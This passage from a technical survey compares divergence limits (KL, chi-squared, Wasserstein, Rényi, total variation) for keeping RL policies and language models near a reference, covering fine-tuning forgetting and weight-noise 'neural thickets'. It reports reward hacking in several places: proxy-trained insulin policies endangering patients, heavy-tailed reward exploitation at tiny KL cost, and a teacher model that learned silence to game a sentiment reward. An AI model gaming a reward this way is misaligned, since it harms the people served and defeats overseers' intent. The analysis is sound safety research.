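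One compromise is to use a broader state distribution. If a tenth of the test states come from a collection of hazards, and ice makes up 5% of that collection, the reversal adds 0.023 nats, which is enough to exceed the limit. This works only for hazards that somebody thought to include.

### Small changes that lead to different states

A policy can also change slightly in every state and end up in states that the original seldom visited. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a diabetes treatment simulator. The true reward measures the patient's health, but the proxy reward prioritises saving money on insulin. A policy trained on the proxy gave only slightly less insulin than the original but left patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

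Their remedy compares occupancy measures, which record how often each policy takes each action in each state. They measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, the sum of p²/q minus 1, which penalises large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does. Let r be the correlation between the true and proxy rewards over the original policy's states and actions. If ΔJ and ΔJ̃ are the changes in average true and proxy reward per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the original policy, then

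$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta\tilde J}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With r = 0.6 and a χ² divergence of 1, the proxy reward must rise by more than 0.8 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any real improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in four control environments. The table shows the true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose:

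| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| χ² penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |

The KL penalty prevented the worst reward hacking but brought no clear improvement on the pandemic and glucose tasks. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, as judged by the true reward, which a developer would not have.

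Occupancy measures are harder to estimate than KL. They require running the changed policy and, in this method, training a second network to distinguish its states and actions from the original policy's. They also describe only one environment, so they don't solve the problem of the colder city.

### Differences between actions

Suppose a car's policy steers 5° left with probability 0.98, 6° left with probability 0.01 and 30° right with probability 0.01. Swapping the first two probabilities barely changes the car's path, while swapping the first and last sends it off the road. Each swap produces a policy with a KL divergence of 4.4 nats from the original.

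The problem is worst for near-deterministic policies. In the earlier Gaussian calculation, a harmless shift in the mean action can give a divergence of 50 nats when the policy's noise is small enough. The divergence between two deterministic policies that choose different actions is infinite.

A KL ball can make a precise controller look more robust than it is. Suppose each unit of steering error reduces return by 100 points, and the policy's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Under a KL limit of 0.01, the mean can shift by only 0.0014, so the predicted worst loss is 0.14 points. If the steering motor is off by 0.1, the loss is 10 points.

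The Wasserstein distance, also called the optimal-transport distance, takes the size of the difference into account. It is the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other:

$$W(p,q) = \min_{\text{pairings of } p \text{ and } q}\mathbb{E}\left[c(a,a')\right]$$

where c(a, a′) is the cost of replacing action a with a′. With cost measured in degrees, the harmless steering change has a distance of 0.97 and the dangerous one a distance of 34.

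Terpin, Lanzetti and colleagues (2022), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization with Optimal Transport Discrepancies*, use this distance, averaged over visited states, as a trust region. They show that the best update replaces each action a with the a′ that maximises

$$A^{\pi}(s,a') - \lambda\,c(a,a')$$

where a single number λ sets the price of moving probability and is chosen to satisfy the limit. Finding the best policy thus reduces to a one-dimensional search for λ.

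Reversing the sign of the advantage gives the worst policy instead. If the cost is squared distance and the limit ε is small, the worst first-order drop in return is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}\left[\|\nabla_a A^{\pi}(s,a)\|^2\right]}$$

The corresponding KL formula depends on how much the advantage varies among the actions the policy already takes. The Wasserstein formula depends on how steeply the advantage changes with the action, which matters even for a policy that always takes the same action.

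Terpin and colleagues illustrate the difference with CliffWalking, a grid world. Two deterministic policies differ in one square, where one moves down and the other moves right. Their KL divergence is infinite, so TRPO cannot get from one to the other, however large the trust region. The transport distance is the distance between those two actions, weighted by how often the policy visits the square. The KL divergence between softmax policies would be finite.

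They compared their method with TRPO, PPO and several others on six tasks, with ten runs per task. It generally reached higher final returns with less variation between runs. On the continuous tasks it roughly matched the best alternative, except on Swimmer, where it gained more than 50%. The experiments did not test how the trained policies responded to disturbances.

They also prove that an update with exact advantages never lowers return. The update replaces each action only with one whose advantage is at least as high, so by the performance-difference lemma, return cannot fall, whichever states the new policy visits. This does not guarantee robustness, because other policies in the same ball can still be much worse than the original.

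Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, apply the idea to language. If a model shown a picture of a small cat answers "kitten" instead of "cat", KL can count this as large a change as answering "table". They replace the usual KL penalty with a Wasserstein penalty based on the distance between tokens' embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens inside the model).

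When both models had two billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred the Wasserstein-trained model's answers to the KL-trained model's 61% of the time on summarisation and 62% on dialogue. At seven billion parameters, the summarisation figure was only 53%. The Wasserstein and KL penalties had a correlation of 0.92 during training.

A Wasserstein ball can also mislead if its cost function is poorly chosen. Embeddings tend to place words with similar uses close together, even if their meanings differ in a way that matters, so a cost function based on embedding distance could count changing "take one tablet" to "take ten tablets" as a small step. Preventing that requires a cost function based on consequences, which is much harder to specify.

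### Replacing or shifting actions

Another option is to define the neighbourhood by what might go wrong with the actions. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) study two versions. In the first, an adversary has probability α of replacing the policy's action with its own. In the second, the adversary shifts every action, so the robot carries out (1−α)a + αā, where a is the policy's choice and ā the adversary's. They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant force, such as extra weight.

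With α = 0.1, replacement can lower the probability of gentle braking on ice from 99% to no lower than 89%, however rare ice is. If actions lie between −1 and 1, shifting with the same α moves each one by at most 0.2, regardless of the policy's own noise.

Under replacement, the mixed policy keeps at least 1−α of every action's original probability, so in every state its total variation from the original is at most α and its forward KL is at most −log(1−α), or 0.105 nats for α = 0.1. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) also notes the close connection with total variation. Even a small α can do great damage over a long task. With α = 0.01, the adversary cuts the cart's return from 91.6 to 47.6.

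Tessler and colleagues trained simulated robots against both adversaries. On most tasks, the resulting policies performed better than those from a standard method when actions were randomly replaced or the robot's mass changed, and often when there were no disturbances too. But on a pole-balancing task, training against the adversary that replaces actions gave worse results than standard training. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings tuned on another robot may not have suited the task, or that the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn to balance the pole.

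Replacement also allows actions that the original policy would never take, whereas a reverse-KL limit would rule them out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a related result in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If an agent maximises a flawed reward under a total-variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise that reward, even if the original policy is perfectly trustworthy.

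### Extreme rewards

A small KL divergence limits how much probability can shift between outcomes, but not the size of the rewards for those outcomes. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL limit can fail completely for this reason.

Their theorem concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential e⁻ᵗˣ with t > 0. If the reward under the original policy is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with average reward above M and a reverse KL divergence below ε. The version for language models also assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text and that each action adds a token.

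The proof raises the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward, while the KL cost is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\text{reward} > t)}$$

For a heavy-tailed reward, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t rises. The table gives an example in which the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, the original average reward is 1.5, and c = 10. The last column is the order-2 Rényi divergence, the logarithm of 1 + χ²:

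| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Average reward | KL (nats) | Rényi (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

By contrast, if the reward has an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising its average by 15 requires at least 12.2 nats of KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL limit bounds the average of any light-tailed reward.

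The theorem also applies to robustness, with the sign reversed: if a policy's losses are heavy-tailed, a reverse-KL ball of any size contains policies with arbitrarily low average return. The earlier estimate √(2ε Var) fails in this case because the exponential reweighting behind it no longer has a finite total. Bounding the reward prevents this, but Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

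For reward hacking, the theorem assumes that the proxy reward is true utility plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the utility is not, some policies have arbitrarily high proxy reward but almost no KL divergence from the original policy and no more utility than it. If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises utility without bound.

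The independence of error and utility is important for this more hopeful result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normally distributed when utility is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. They state that selecting responses above an ever-higher threshold of proxy reward drives average utility to 0. The limit should be 1, because a response with higher utility needs less error to pass the threshold. Their main point still holds, since utility stops improving even though the error is light-tailed.

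They also tested two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards for random text and the larger model's rewards for text from a chat model looked approximately normal. The larger model's rewards for random text were ambiguous. They also searched for high-reward text and found an input so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. Doing so would raise the average reward by only about 0.026.

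This makes extreme heavy tails less likely in those two models but doesn't rule them out. The tests used at most 30,000 samples each, while the middle row of the table relies on outcomes whose original probability is one in a trillion. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. They also prove only that the bad policies exist, and think training is more likely to increase the reward and the KL divergence together than to find one of these policies.

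Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose limiting Rényi divergence instead. It averages a power of the probability ratio rather than its logarithm, so large increases in rare outcomes cost far more. They prove that such a limit keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. For order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simple version whenever the variance is finite:

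$$|\text{change in average reward}| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\,\left(e^{D_2}-1\right)}$$

Here D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence and Var is the variance of the reward under the original policy. A limit of 0.01 nats on D₂ would keep the table's average reward within 0.09 of its original value. In their experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the proxy reward closer to the true reward than KL penalties did, both with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and when they attacked the reward with chosen tokens. Neither test shows how common heavy tails are in ordinary reward models.

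The problem remains open for KL itself. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves new guarantees for KL-regularised training but still assumes light-tailed noise. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far a policy can exploit a flawed reward but does not correct the reward.

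### Long outputs

A divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. If the original model produces an event with probability p, a model that always produces it and otherwise behaves like the original has a reverse KL divergence of −log p. With 10 nats, a model can therefore do in every response what the original does once in 22,000 responses.

Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation, rewarding it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. Each conversation had 256 tokens and a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from the base model. The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher often got an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. They used most of the budget early to establish the silence, and staying silent after that added very little KL divergence.

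A language model judged the base model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%. With longer conversations and the same total KL budget, the KL per token fell, but the share of empty replies stayed about the same for the 10-nat agents and rose for the 20-nat agents. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend thinking in terms of total KL rather than KL per token.

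They doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave this way. The base model gives such behaviour some probability because it cannot rule it out, and training can exploit that uncertainty. They prove a version of this for an idealised predictor. In an unfamiliar situation, a policy can get almost the highest possible reward while staying close to the predictor in KL, however safe the people the predictor imitates are, so a small KL divergence from a model of trusted people does not guarantee that the policy will behave like them.

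Total KL can mislead too, because a long response may accumulate 10 nats through harmless changes of wording. The position of a change also matters. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a change to an early token can affect everything after it. Its training method therefore weights the limit on each token by position and adds a cumulative budget for the text so far.

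A guarantee requires an extremely small limit on the KL at each token. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL of 0.0001 nats at any token, Li and colleagues calculate that the classical bound on the surrogate's error is 1,677, although the reward cannot exceed 1. Their best new bound is between 4 and 8, depending on what is known about the divergence, and this is still too large to guarantee anything. One of their formulas, (4/3)T^{3/2}δ for T tokens and a maximum KL of δ, falls below 1 at this length only when δ is under about 0.000003 nats.

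### Policies the network cannot produce

A KL ball over all policies can also make a policy look less robust than it is, because the worst policy in the ball may be one that the network cannot produce. The earlier robot has a mean action of θs, where the sensor s alternates between 1 and −1. If its actions have a standard deviation of 1 and it loses one point for every unit it ends up to the right, a KL limit of 0.01 lets an unrestricted policy shift every action 0.14 to the right, which loses 14 points over 100 steps. Changing θ by 0.14 gives the same KL divergence, but the shifts alternate between right and left and cancel, so the loss is zero.

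For small ε, the worst drop among policies the network can produce is R times the worst drop among all policies, where R² is the share of the advantage's variance that a linear combination of the entries of ∇log π can explain. If R² is 0.04, the unrestricted ball overstates the worst drop by a factor of five. The gap should be smaller for a large, flexible network, which can change its behaviour in different states more independently.

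Terpin and colleagues faced a related problem in training. Their formula gives the best update over all policies, but a network with continuous actions may be unable to match it, so they used gradient steps to move the network towards it.

The worst policy in a KL ball may also require parameters far from the network's current ones. For policy B of the two-joint robot, the KL ball's worst case lowers return by 0.71 and requires a parameter change of length 1.41. If the only threat is a weight error of length at most 0.1, return can fall by at most about 0.05.

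The unrestricted ball is more appropriate when the change can come from something other than the network's parameters. A faulty motor, an attacker who alters the model's outputs, or a different network trained to copy the policy can produce behaviour that no setting of the original network's weights would.

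## Which distance tracks changes in language models' behaviour?

Researchers have compared weight distance with output distance in two kinds of experiment on language models. In the first, a model learns a new task and loses old abilities. KL divergence on the new task predicts how much the model forgets better than the weight distances tried so far, although the relationship is much weaker in language models than in the small network where it was strongest. In the second, adding random noise to a model's weights, selecting among the resulting models and having them vote greatly raises test scores, but adding random biases to the outputs of an unchanged model does nearly as well or better on most tasks.

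### Forgetting after fine-tuning

Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities, which is called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches the model to reproduce answers from elsewhere, with reinforcement learning (RL), which has the model write its own answers and rewards the correct ones. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. They measured forgetting by the drop in scores on unrelated benchmarks or, for the robot, on opening and closing drawers. At equal performance on the new task, RL forgot much less than SFT, even though the RL training used no KL penalty.

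Looking for the cause required far more training runs than is practical with large models, so the researchers built a small test called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. They first trained the network on this task and on recognising clothes from the FashionMNIST dataset, using 500 images for each. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes.

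The design works because equally accurate policies can be at very different distances from the original. The first round of training used random labels of the correct parity, so the original network should spread its probability about evenly over the five correct digits. One version of SFT then labelled every even digit 0, and another labelled it 0 or 4 at random. A network that learned these labels perfectly would be about 1.61 nats from the original in reverse KL under the first version and 0.92 under the second. RL rewards any even digit, so it can leave the original spread almost unchanged.

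Shenfeld and colleagues made about 500 runs per method, including checkpoints from partway through training, and fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting against each candidate distance. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Distance between original and fine-tuned network | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
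| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Weight change, L1 (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The table doesn't include ordinary Euclidean distance between the weights, so it doesn't directly test the Euclidean ball. The Euclidean distance between output probabilities did slightly worse than two of the weight measures, so not every output distance beats every weight distance.

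Forward KL may do best because it keeps growing after the other output distances have levelled off. Suppose SFT is pushing a network from an even spread over five digits towards always answering 0:

| Probability left on each of the other four digits | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.76 |
| 0.01% | 5.76 | 1.61 | 0.80 |

Between these two points the network's answers hardly change, but its weights are still moving and it may still be forgetting. Only forward KL captures much of this. If that is the explanation, forward KL predicts forgetting partly because it reflects how hard training has pushed the weights, as well as how much the network's behaviour has changed. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this.

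Their best evidence that KL matters comes from an intervention in which they used SFT to train networks on the correct labels closest in KL to the original network's own answers. These networks forgot less than those trained with RL. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network also reproduced RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting, so what the network learned mattered more than the algorithm used to train it.

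They also prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original in reverse KL. Forward KL was the better predictor, but the proof couldn't use it, because a policy that never errs is infinitely far in forward KL from any original that sometimes errs.

For the language models, the same kind of curve on forward KL had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit to noise in estimating KL and accuracy. They report that no weight measure tracked forgetting consistently in any of their experiments, but their table of R² values covers only the small network. It is therefore still unclear how much worse weight distance is than KL at tracking forgetting in a language model.

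### Why did Fisher weighting help so little?

The Fisher-weighted measure scored 0.58, while KL divergence scored 0.96. This gap is surprising because ½δᵀFδ should equal the KL divergence for small steps. Shenfeld and colleagues don't explain the gap, so the explanation that follows is inferred from their set-up.

Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the Fisher matrix over inputs from the old task, but averaged the KL divergence over inputs from the new one. The Fisher measure was therefore approximating the KL divergence on old-task inputs, which sounds more relevant to forgetting than the KL divergence on new-task inputs.

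The steps were also large. A change from an even spread to a single answer is a KL divergence of more than a nat, while the quadratic formula for the saturated policy discussed earlier was already wrong by a factor of eight at 0.08 nats. The network has about 536,000 parameters, so a full matrix would have nearly 290 billion entries. The matrix used was probably diagonal, which would leave out the pairwise terms.

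Two more measurements would help to separate these explanations. If the exact KL divergence on the old task's inputs predicted forgetting well, the approximation would be the problem. A Fisher measure averaged over the new task's inputs would show how much of the gap comes from the choice of inputs.

### Sparse updates that came from rounding

Another weight-space explanation is that RL causes less forgetting because it changes fewer weights. Mukherjee and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL updates only a small part of a language model, while SFT changes nearly all of it. Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same sparsity and traced it to training in bfloat16.

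Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update smaller than about 0.00003 is lost to rounding. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the lowest used for the language models, the Adam optimiser moves a weight by roughly 0.00001 per step. A thousand such steps in the same direction would double a weight of 0.01 in a more precise format, but would leave it unchanged in bfloat16 because each step is rounded away before the next.

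When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically, but the weight changes were no longer sparse. The count of changed weights can therefore depend on the number format while performance stays the same. The weight changes also had full rank under every algorithm, so RL didn't restrict them to a few directions.

### Does the link hold in other language models?

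In ordinary fine-tuning, where tasks share weights and nothing protects the old one, a larger KL divergence on the new task usually comes with more forgetting, but the definition of KL doesn't guarantee this for every policy in a KL ball. In ParityMNIST, an extra input indicates whether the image shows a digit or a piece of clothing, so in principle the network's behaviour could change completely on digits and not at all on clothes. Mixing some clothes into the fine-tuning data would probably reduce forgetting without reducing the KL divergence on digits.

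Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL on the new task because a large model has too many old abilities to test. They acknowledge that they cannot explain the mechanism.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the relationship between forward KL and forgetting in Llama and Qwen models trained on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown (the arithmetic puzzle from the evolution-strategy experiments). They agree that RL forgets less than SFT because it trains on the model's own current answers. But over 18 runs on two small models, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52. Squaring it gives 0.27, compared with Shenfeld and colleagues' 0.71, although theirs comes from a quadratic curve, which will always fit somewhat better than a straight line.

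Much of the correlation comes from the contrast between RL, which had low KL and little forgetting, and SFT, which had higher KL and more forgetting. Chen and colleagues also compared SFT on a larger model's answers with SFT on the original model's own correct answers. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger KL divergence showed less forgetting.

KL values also can't be compared directly between tasks. A Llama model trained with RL on Countdown had a KL divergence of 70.6 and showed no forgetting, while a Qwen model trained with SFT on general knowledge had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14 points. Countdown produced much larger divergences, perhaps because its answers are longer and KL adds up over tokens. Within instruction following, the six runs rank in the same order by KL and by forgetting, but on the other two tasks the orders match only roughly. A KL threshold for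 acceptable forgetting would therefore have to be set separately for each task, if it worked at all.

A February 2026 paper found an even weaker link. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, taught models new facts from raw documents, without RL. They correlated the average KL per token on those documents with the loss of instruction-following and mathematical ability:

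| Model and documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, invented news | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Qwen 7B, invented news | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Llama 8B, biomedical papers | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 7B, biomedical papers | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On the biomedical papers, three of the four correlations have the wrong sign. But each of the eight correlations is calculated from six models, and none exceeds the size of about 0.81 needed for statistical significance at the 5% level. Fine-tuning on the biomedical papers also tended to cause less forgetting, so there was less of it to predict. For example, plain fine-tuning did not change the Llama model's instruction-following score.

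The two studies also measured KL over different distributions of states. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared the models' predictions at each point in the training documents, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues used task prompts that the model had to answer. A model can change its predictions about biomedical prose a great deal without changing how it responds to a user, so KL on documents may be a poor guide to KL on questions.

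A more direct test is to penalise KL and see whether forgetting falls. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried this on the invented news. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the penalty restored nearly all of the mathematics score lost in fine-tuning, raising it from 23.9% to 36.2% (the original model scored 37.2%). For the 7-billion-parameter version, it raised the score only from 24.5% to 27.6%, compared with 49.9% for the original. The larger model's result is evidence against KL only if the penalty kept its KL low, so it would help to report each run's KL next to its score.

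### Random noise and "neural thickets"

A different line of work starts with random steps in weight space. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, published in March, found that noise can make a pretrained model much better at a chosen task. Their method, RandOpt, has four steps:

1. Make 5,000 copies of the model and add Gaussian noise to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
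2. Score each copy on 200 examples of the task.
3. Keep the best 50 copies.
4. Have all 50 answer each test question, and return the most common answer.

Unlike an evolution strategy, RandOpt never updates the weights in response to the scores. Yet it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, and OLMo 3 7B from 64.8% to 85.0%. PPO reached 69.0% with the OLMo model with the same amount of training compute. That comparison favours RandOpt, because RandOpt chose its answers by vote, while the PPO model answered each question once. When Gan and Isola also applied voting to models trained by PPO, GRPO and evolution strategies, those models reached about 79%.

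Gan and Isola explain the gains by arguing that a large pretrained model is surrounded by a "thicket" of specialists, which are nearby weight settings that do better at one task and worse at others. As evidence that the thicket is dense, they report the share of copies with noise added to their weights that do at least as well as the original. With noise of 0.001, this share rose from 0% to 64% on school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 8% to 60% on Countdown as Qwen models grew from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters.

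Even if noise had no real effect on a model, chance variation in its test score would put about half of the copies at or above the original, so a share near 60% is not much higher than chance alone would produce. These figures are therefore clear evidence that larger models tolerate noise better, but weaker evidence that good specialists surround them. Gan and Isola's other measure, the share of copies that beat the original by a set margin, avoids much of this problem, and it also grew with model size.

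Their evidence for specialisation has a similar weakness. They ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and found that the rankings became less correlated as models grew. Specialists would produce uncorrelated rankings, but so would equally good copies whose scores differ only by luck. Negative correlations would be more convincing evidence of trade-offs between tasks.

Some of the improvement was also superficial. RandOpt scored 86.7% on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Gan and Isola report that 19.0 percentage points of this came from problems the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. They accept that a thicket may consist partly of answer formats.

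### Biases on the outputs of a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (October 2026), Dufour, Gardès and colleagues reproduced the gains and then asked whether these depended on the neighbourhood in weight space. Adding noise to a single block of OLMo's layers recovered much of the improvement on Countdown. So they left all the weights unchanged and added noise to the scores the model gives to possible next tokens.

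Each "copy" is now the same frozen model with its own list of random biases, one for every token in the vocabulary. The biases stay fixed for every position and every question, and the copy always picks the token with the highest total. Selection and voting work as in RandOpt. The table gives accuracy for OLMo 3 7B, with 50 votes in every column except the first:

| Task | Original | Weight noise (5,000 copies) | Output biases (1,000 copies) | Ordinary sampling |
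|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.7% | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 89.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 63.3% | 80.7% | 81.3% | 77.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics) | 38.0% | 48.3% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 64.3% | 76.1% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| ROCStories (ordering sentences) | 65.2% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 65.3% |
| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 28.6% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 36.3% |

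Output biases match or beat weight noise on five of the seven tasks with a fifth as many copies. With 1,000 copies each, biases lead by more on MATH-500, 81.3% to 74.7%. When Dufour and colleagues gave both methods 5,000 copies, they found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each method scored higher in three of the other six. The chemistry result overstates the benefit of biases, which raised the score partly by making the model name the most common class of reaction more often.

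The last column suggests that most of the gain comes from sampling and voting. It shows the results of a majority vote over 50 answers sampled from the original model at a temperature of 0.7, without persistent copies or selection. This method beats weight noise on Countdown. Selection matters more for weaker models. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model reached at most 34.3% on Countdown by sampling and voting, compared with 37.4% with weight noise and selection.

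Gan and Isola had also tried sampling and voting with OLMo on Countdown, but reported only 66.8%, compared with Dufour and colleagues' 92.1%. The later paper allowed longer answers on some tasks, but apparently not on this one. Much of the case against thickets depends on how strong this baseline is, so the unresolved difference is worth investigating.

### What the first-order argument establishes

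Dufour and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why weight noise and output biases should act alike. If ℓ(x) is the list of token scores after text x, and **J**(x) is its matrix of derivatives with respect to the weights, then for small noise σε

$$\ell_{\theta+\sigma\epsilon}(x) \approx \ell_\theta(x) + \sigma\,\mathbf{J}(x)\,\epsilon$$

To first order, weight noise adds a random shift to the scores. They tested this on OLMo by checking how many of the changes in the model's top token the formula reproduced. It reproduced 89.7% at σ = 0.001, 75.9% at 0.002 and 47.2% at 0.004, so the approximation is already poor at the upper end of the range that Gan and Isola used.

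The argument does not rule out specialists, because a linear response is compatible with them. Every change to the weights acts through the token scores, since the model has no other output. The shift **J**(x)ε varies with the text, while an output bias is the same everywhere, so the two kinds of noise are not equivalent even when the formula is exact. Small steps of ordinary gradient training also change the scores to first order, yet they can teach a model something useful. The experiments are stronger evidence, because a frozen model has no neighbours in weight space to draw on.

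It is easier to see what an output bias does in terms of KL divergence. If the biases have standard deviation τ and the model gives token v probability p_v, then for small τ the expected divergence at that position is about

$$\tfrac12\,\tau^2\Bigl(1-\sum_v p_v^2\Bigr)$$

This is 0.25τ² when two tokens are tied and about 0.01τ² when the model is 99% sure of one of two. Biases therefore mostly change close choices and have little effect on confident ones, which makes them a good way to vary a model's answers without breaking it. Weight noise has no built-in protection for confident choices, but it may have much the same effect if it is small enough.

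Dufour and colleagues say their results show that these gains don't require useful structure near the pretrained weights, but don't rule it out. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, whereas Gan and Isola measured density up to 32 billion. A search more systematic than random guessing might also find specialists that output biases can't imitate.

Dufour and colleagues compared weight noise with output biases using equal numbers of copies and votes, but this does not control for how far each copy's behaviour moved. One could measure each copy's KL divergence from the original on the same prompts, then compare noisy-weight copies with biased copies at equal KL. If the noisy-weight copies still scored higher on a task, and kept that advantage on new questions, that would be evidence for specialists in weight space.

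## How can the two kinds of neighbourhood be combined?

A researcher can change a policy's weights and use its behaviour to decide how far to change them. Adaptive parameter noise and safe mutations work this way. Researchers have also used the idea to measure how much of parameter space behaves like a given network, and to train networks against the most damaging weight change of a given KL size. The same approach gives a practical robustness test, which scales every weight change to produce the same expected KL divergence.

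### The volume of weights that behave alike

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, measure the region around a trained network in which networks behave almost identically to it. They start at the trained weights and move in a straight line in a direction u until the expected forward KL divergence from the original network reaches a threshold ε, usually 0.01 nats. The distance travelled is the radius r(u). The region contains every point before the threshold in every direction.

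This makes it a star domain, a shape that contains the whole straight line from its centre to any of its points. It leaves out networks that behave like the original if the straight line to them passes through networks that behave differently. This excludes most networks made by reordering the original's hidden units.

For a network with n weights, the volume of the region is

$$\text{volume} = V_n\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[r(u)^n\right]$$

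where Vₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 and u is a uniformly random direction. The estimator draws some directions, finds each radius by binary search, and averages rⁿ. It is unbiased, but in practice it nearly always gives a number that is far too small, because the average depends on rare directions in which the region is very long.

Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 semi-axes of length 1 and 500 of length 0.01. Its volume equals that of a ball whose radius is the geometric mean of the semi-axes, 0.1. But a line drawn from the centre in a random direction has a component along every axis, including the short ones, so it leaves the ellipsoid at a radius of about 0.014. The square of this radius is close to the harmonic mean of the squared semi-axes. The radius is too small by a factor of about 7, and the volume depends on its 1,000th power, so the volume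 estimate is about 850 orders of magnitude too small. Drawing more directions barely helps, since almost all of them give a similar underestimate.

By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ or more is at most 1 in 10ᵐ. So when two versions of the estimator disagree by many orders of magnitude, the larger estimate is almost certainly the better one.

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by preconditioning, which means favouring directions in which the region is probably long. They multiply each random direction by a matrix P with determinant 1, giving v = Pu, and replace r(u)ⁿ with

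$$\frac{r(v/\|v\|)^n}{\|v\|^n}$$

The denominator corrects for the uneven sampling. For the ellipsoid above, stretching the long axes by 10 and shrinking the short ones by 10 would make the estimate from every sample exact.

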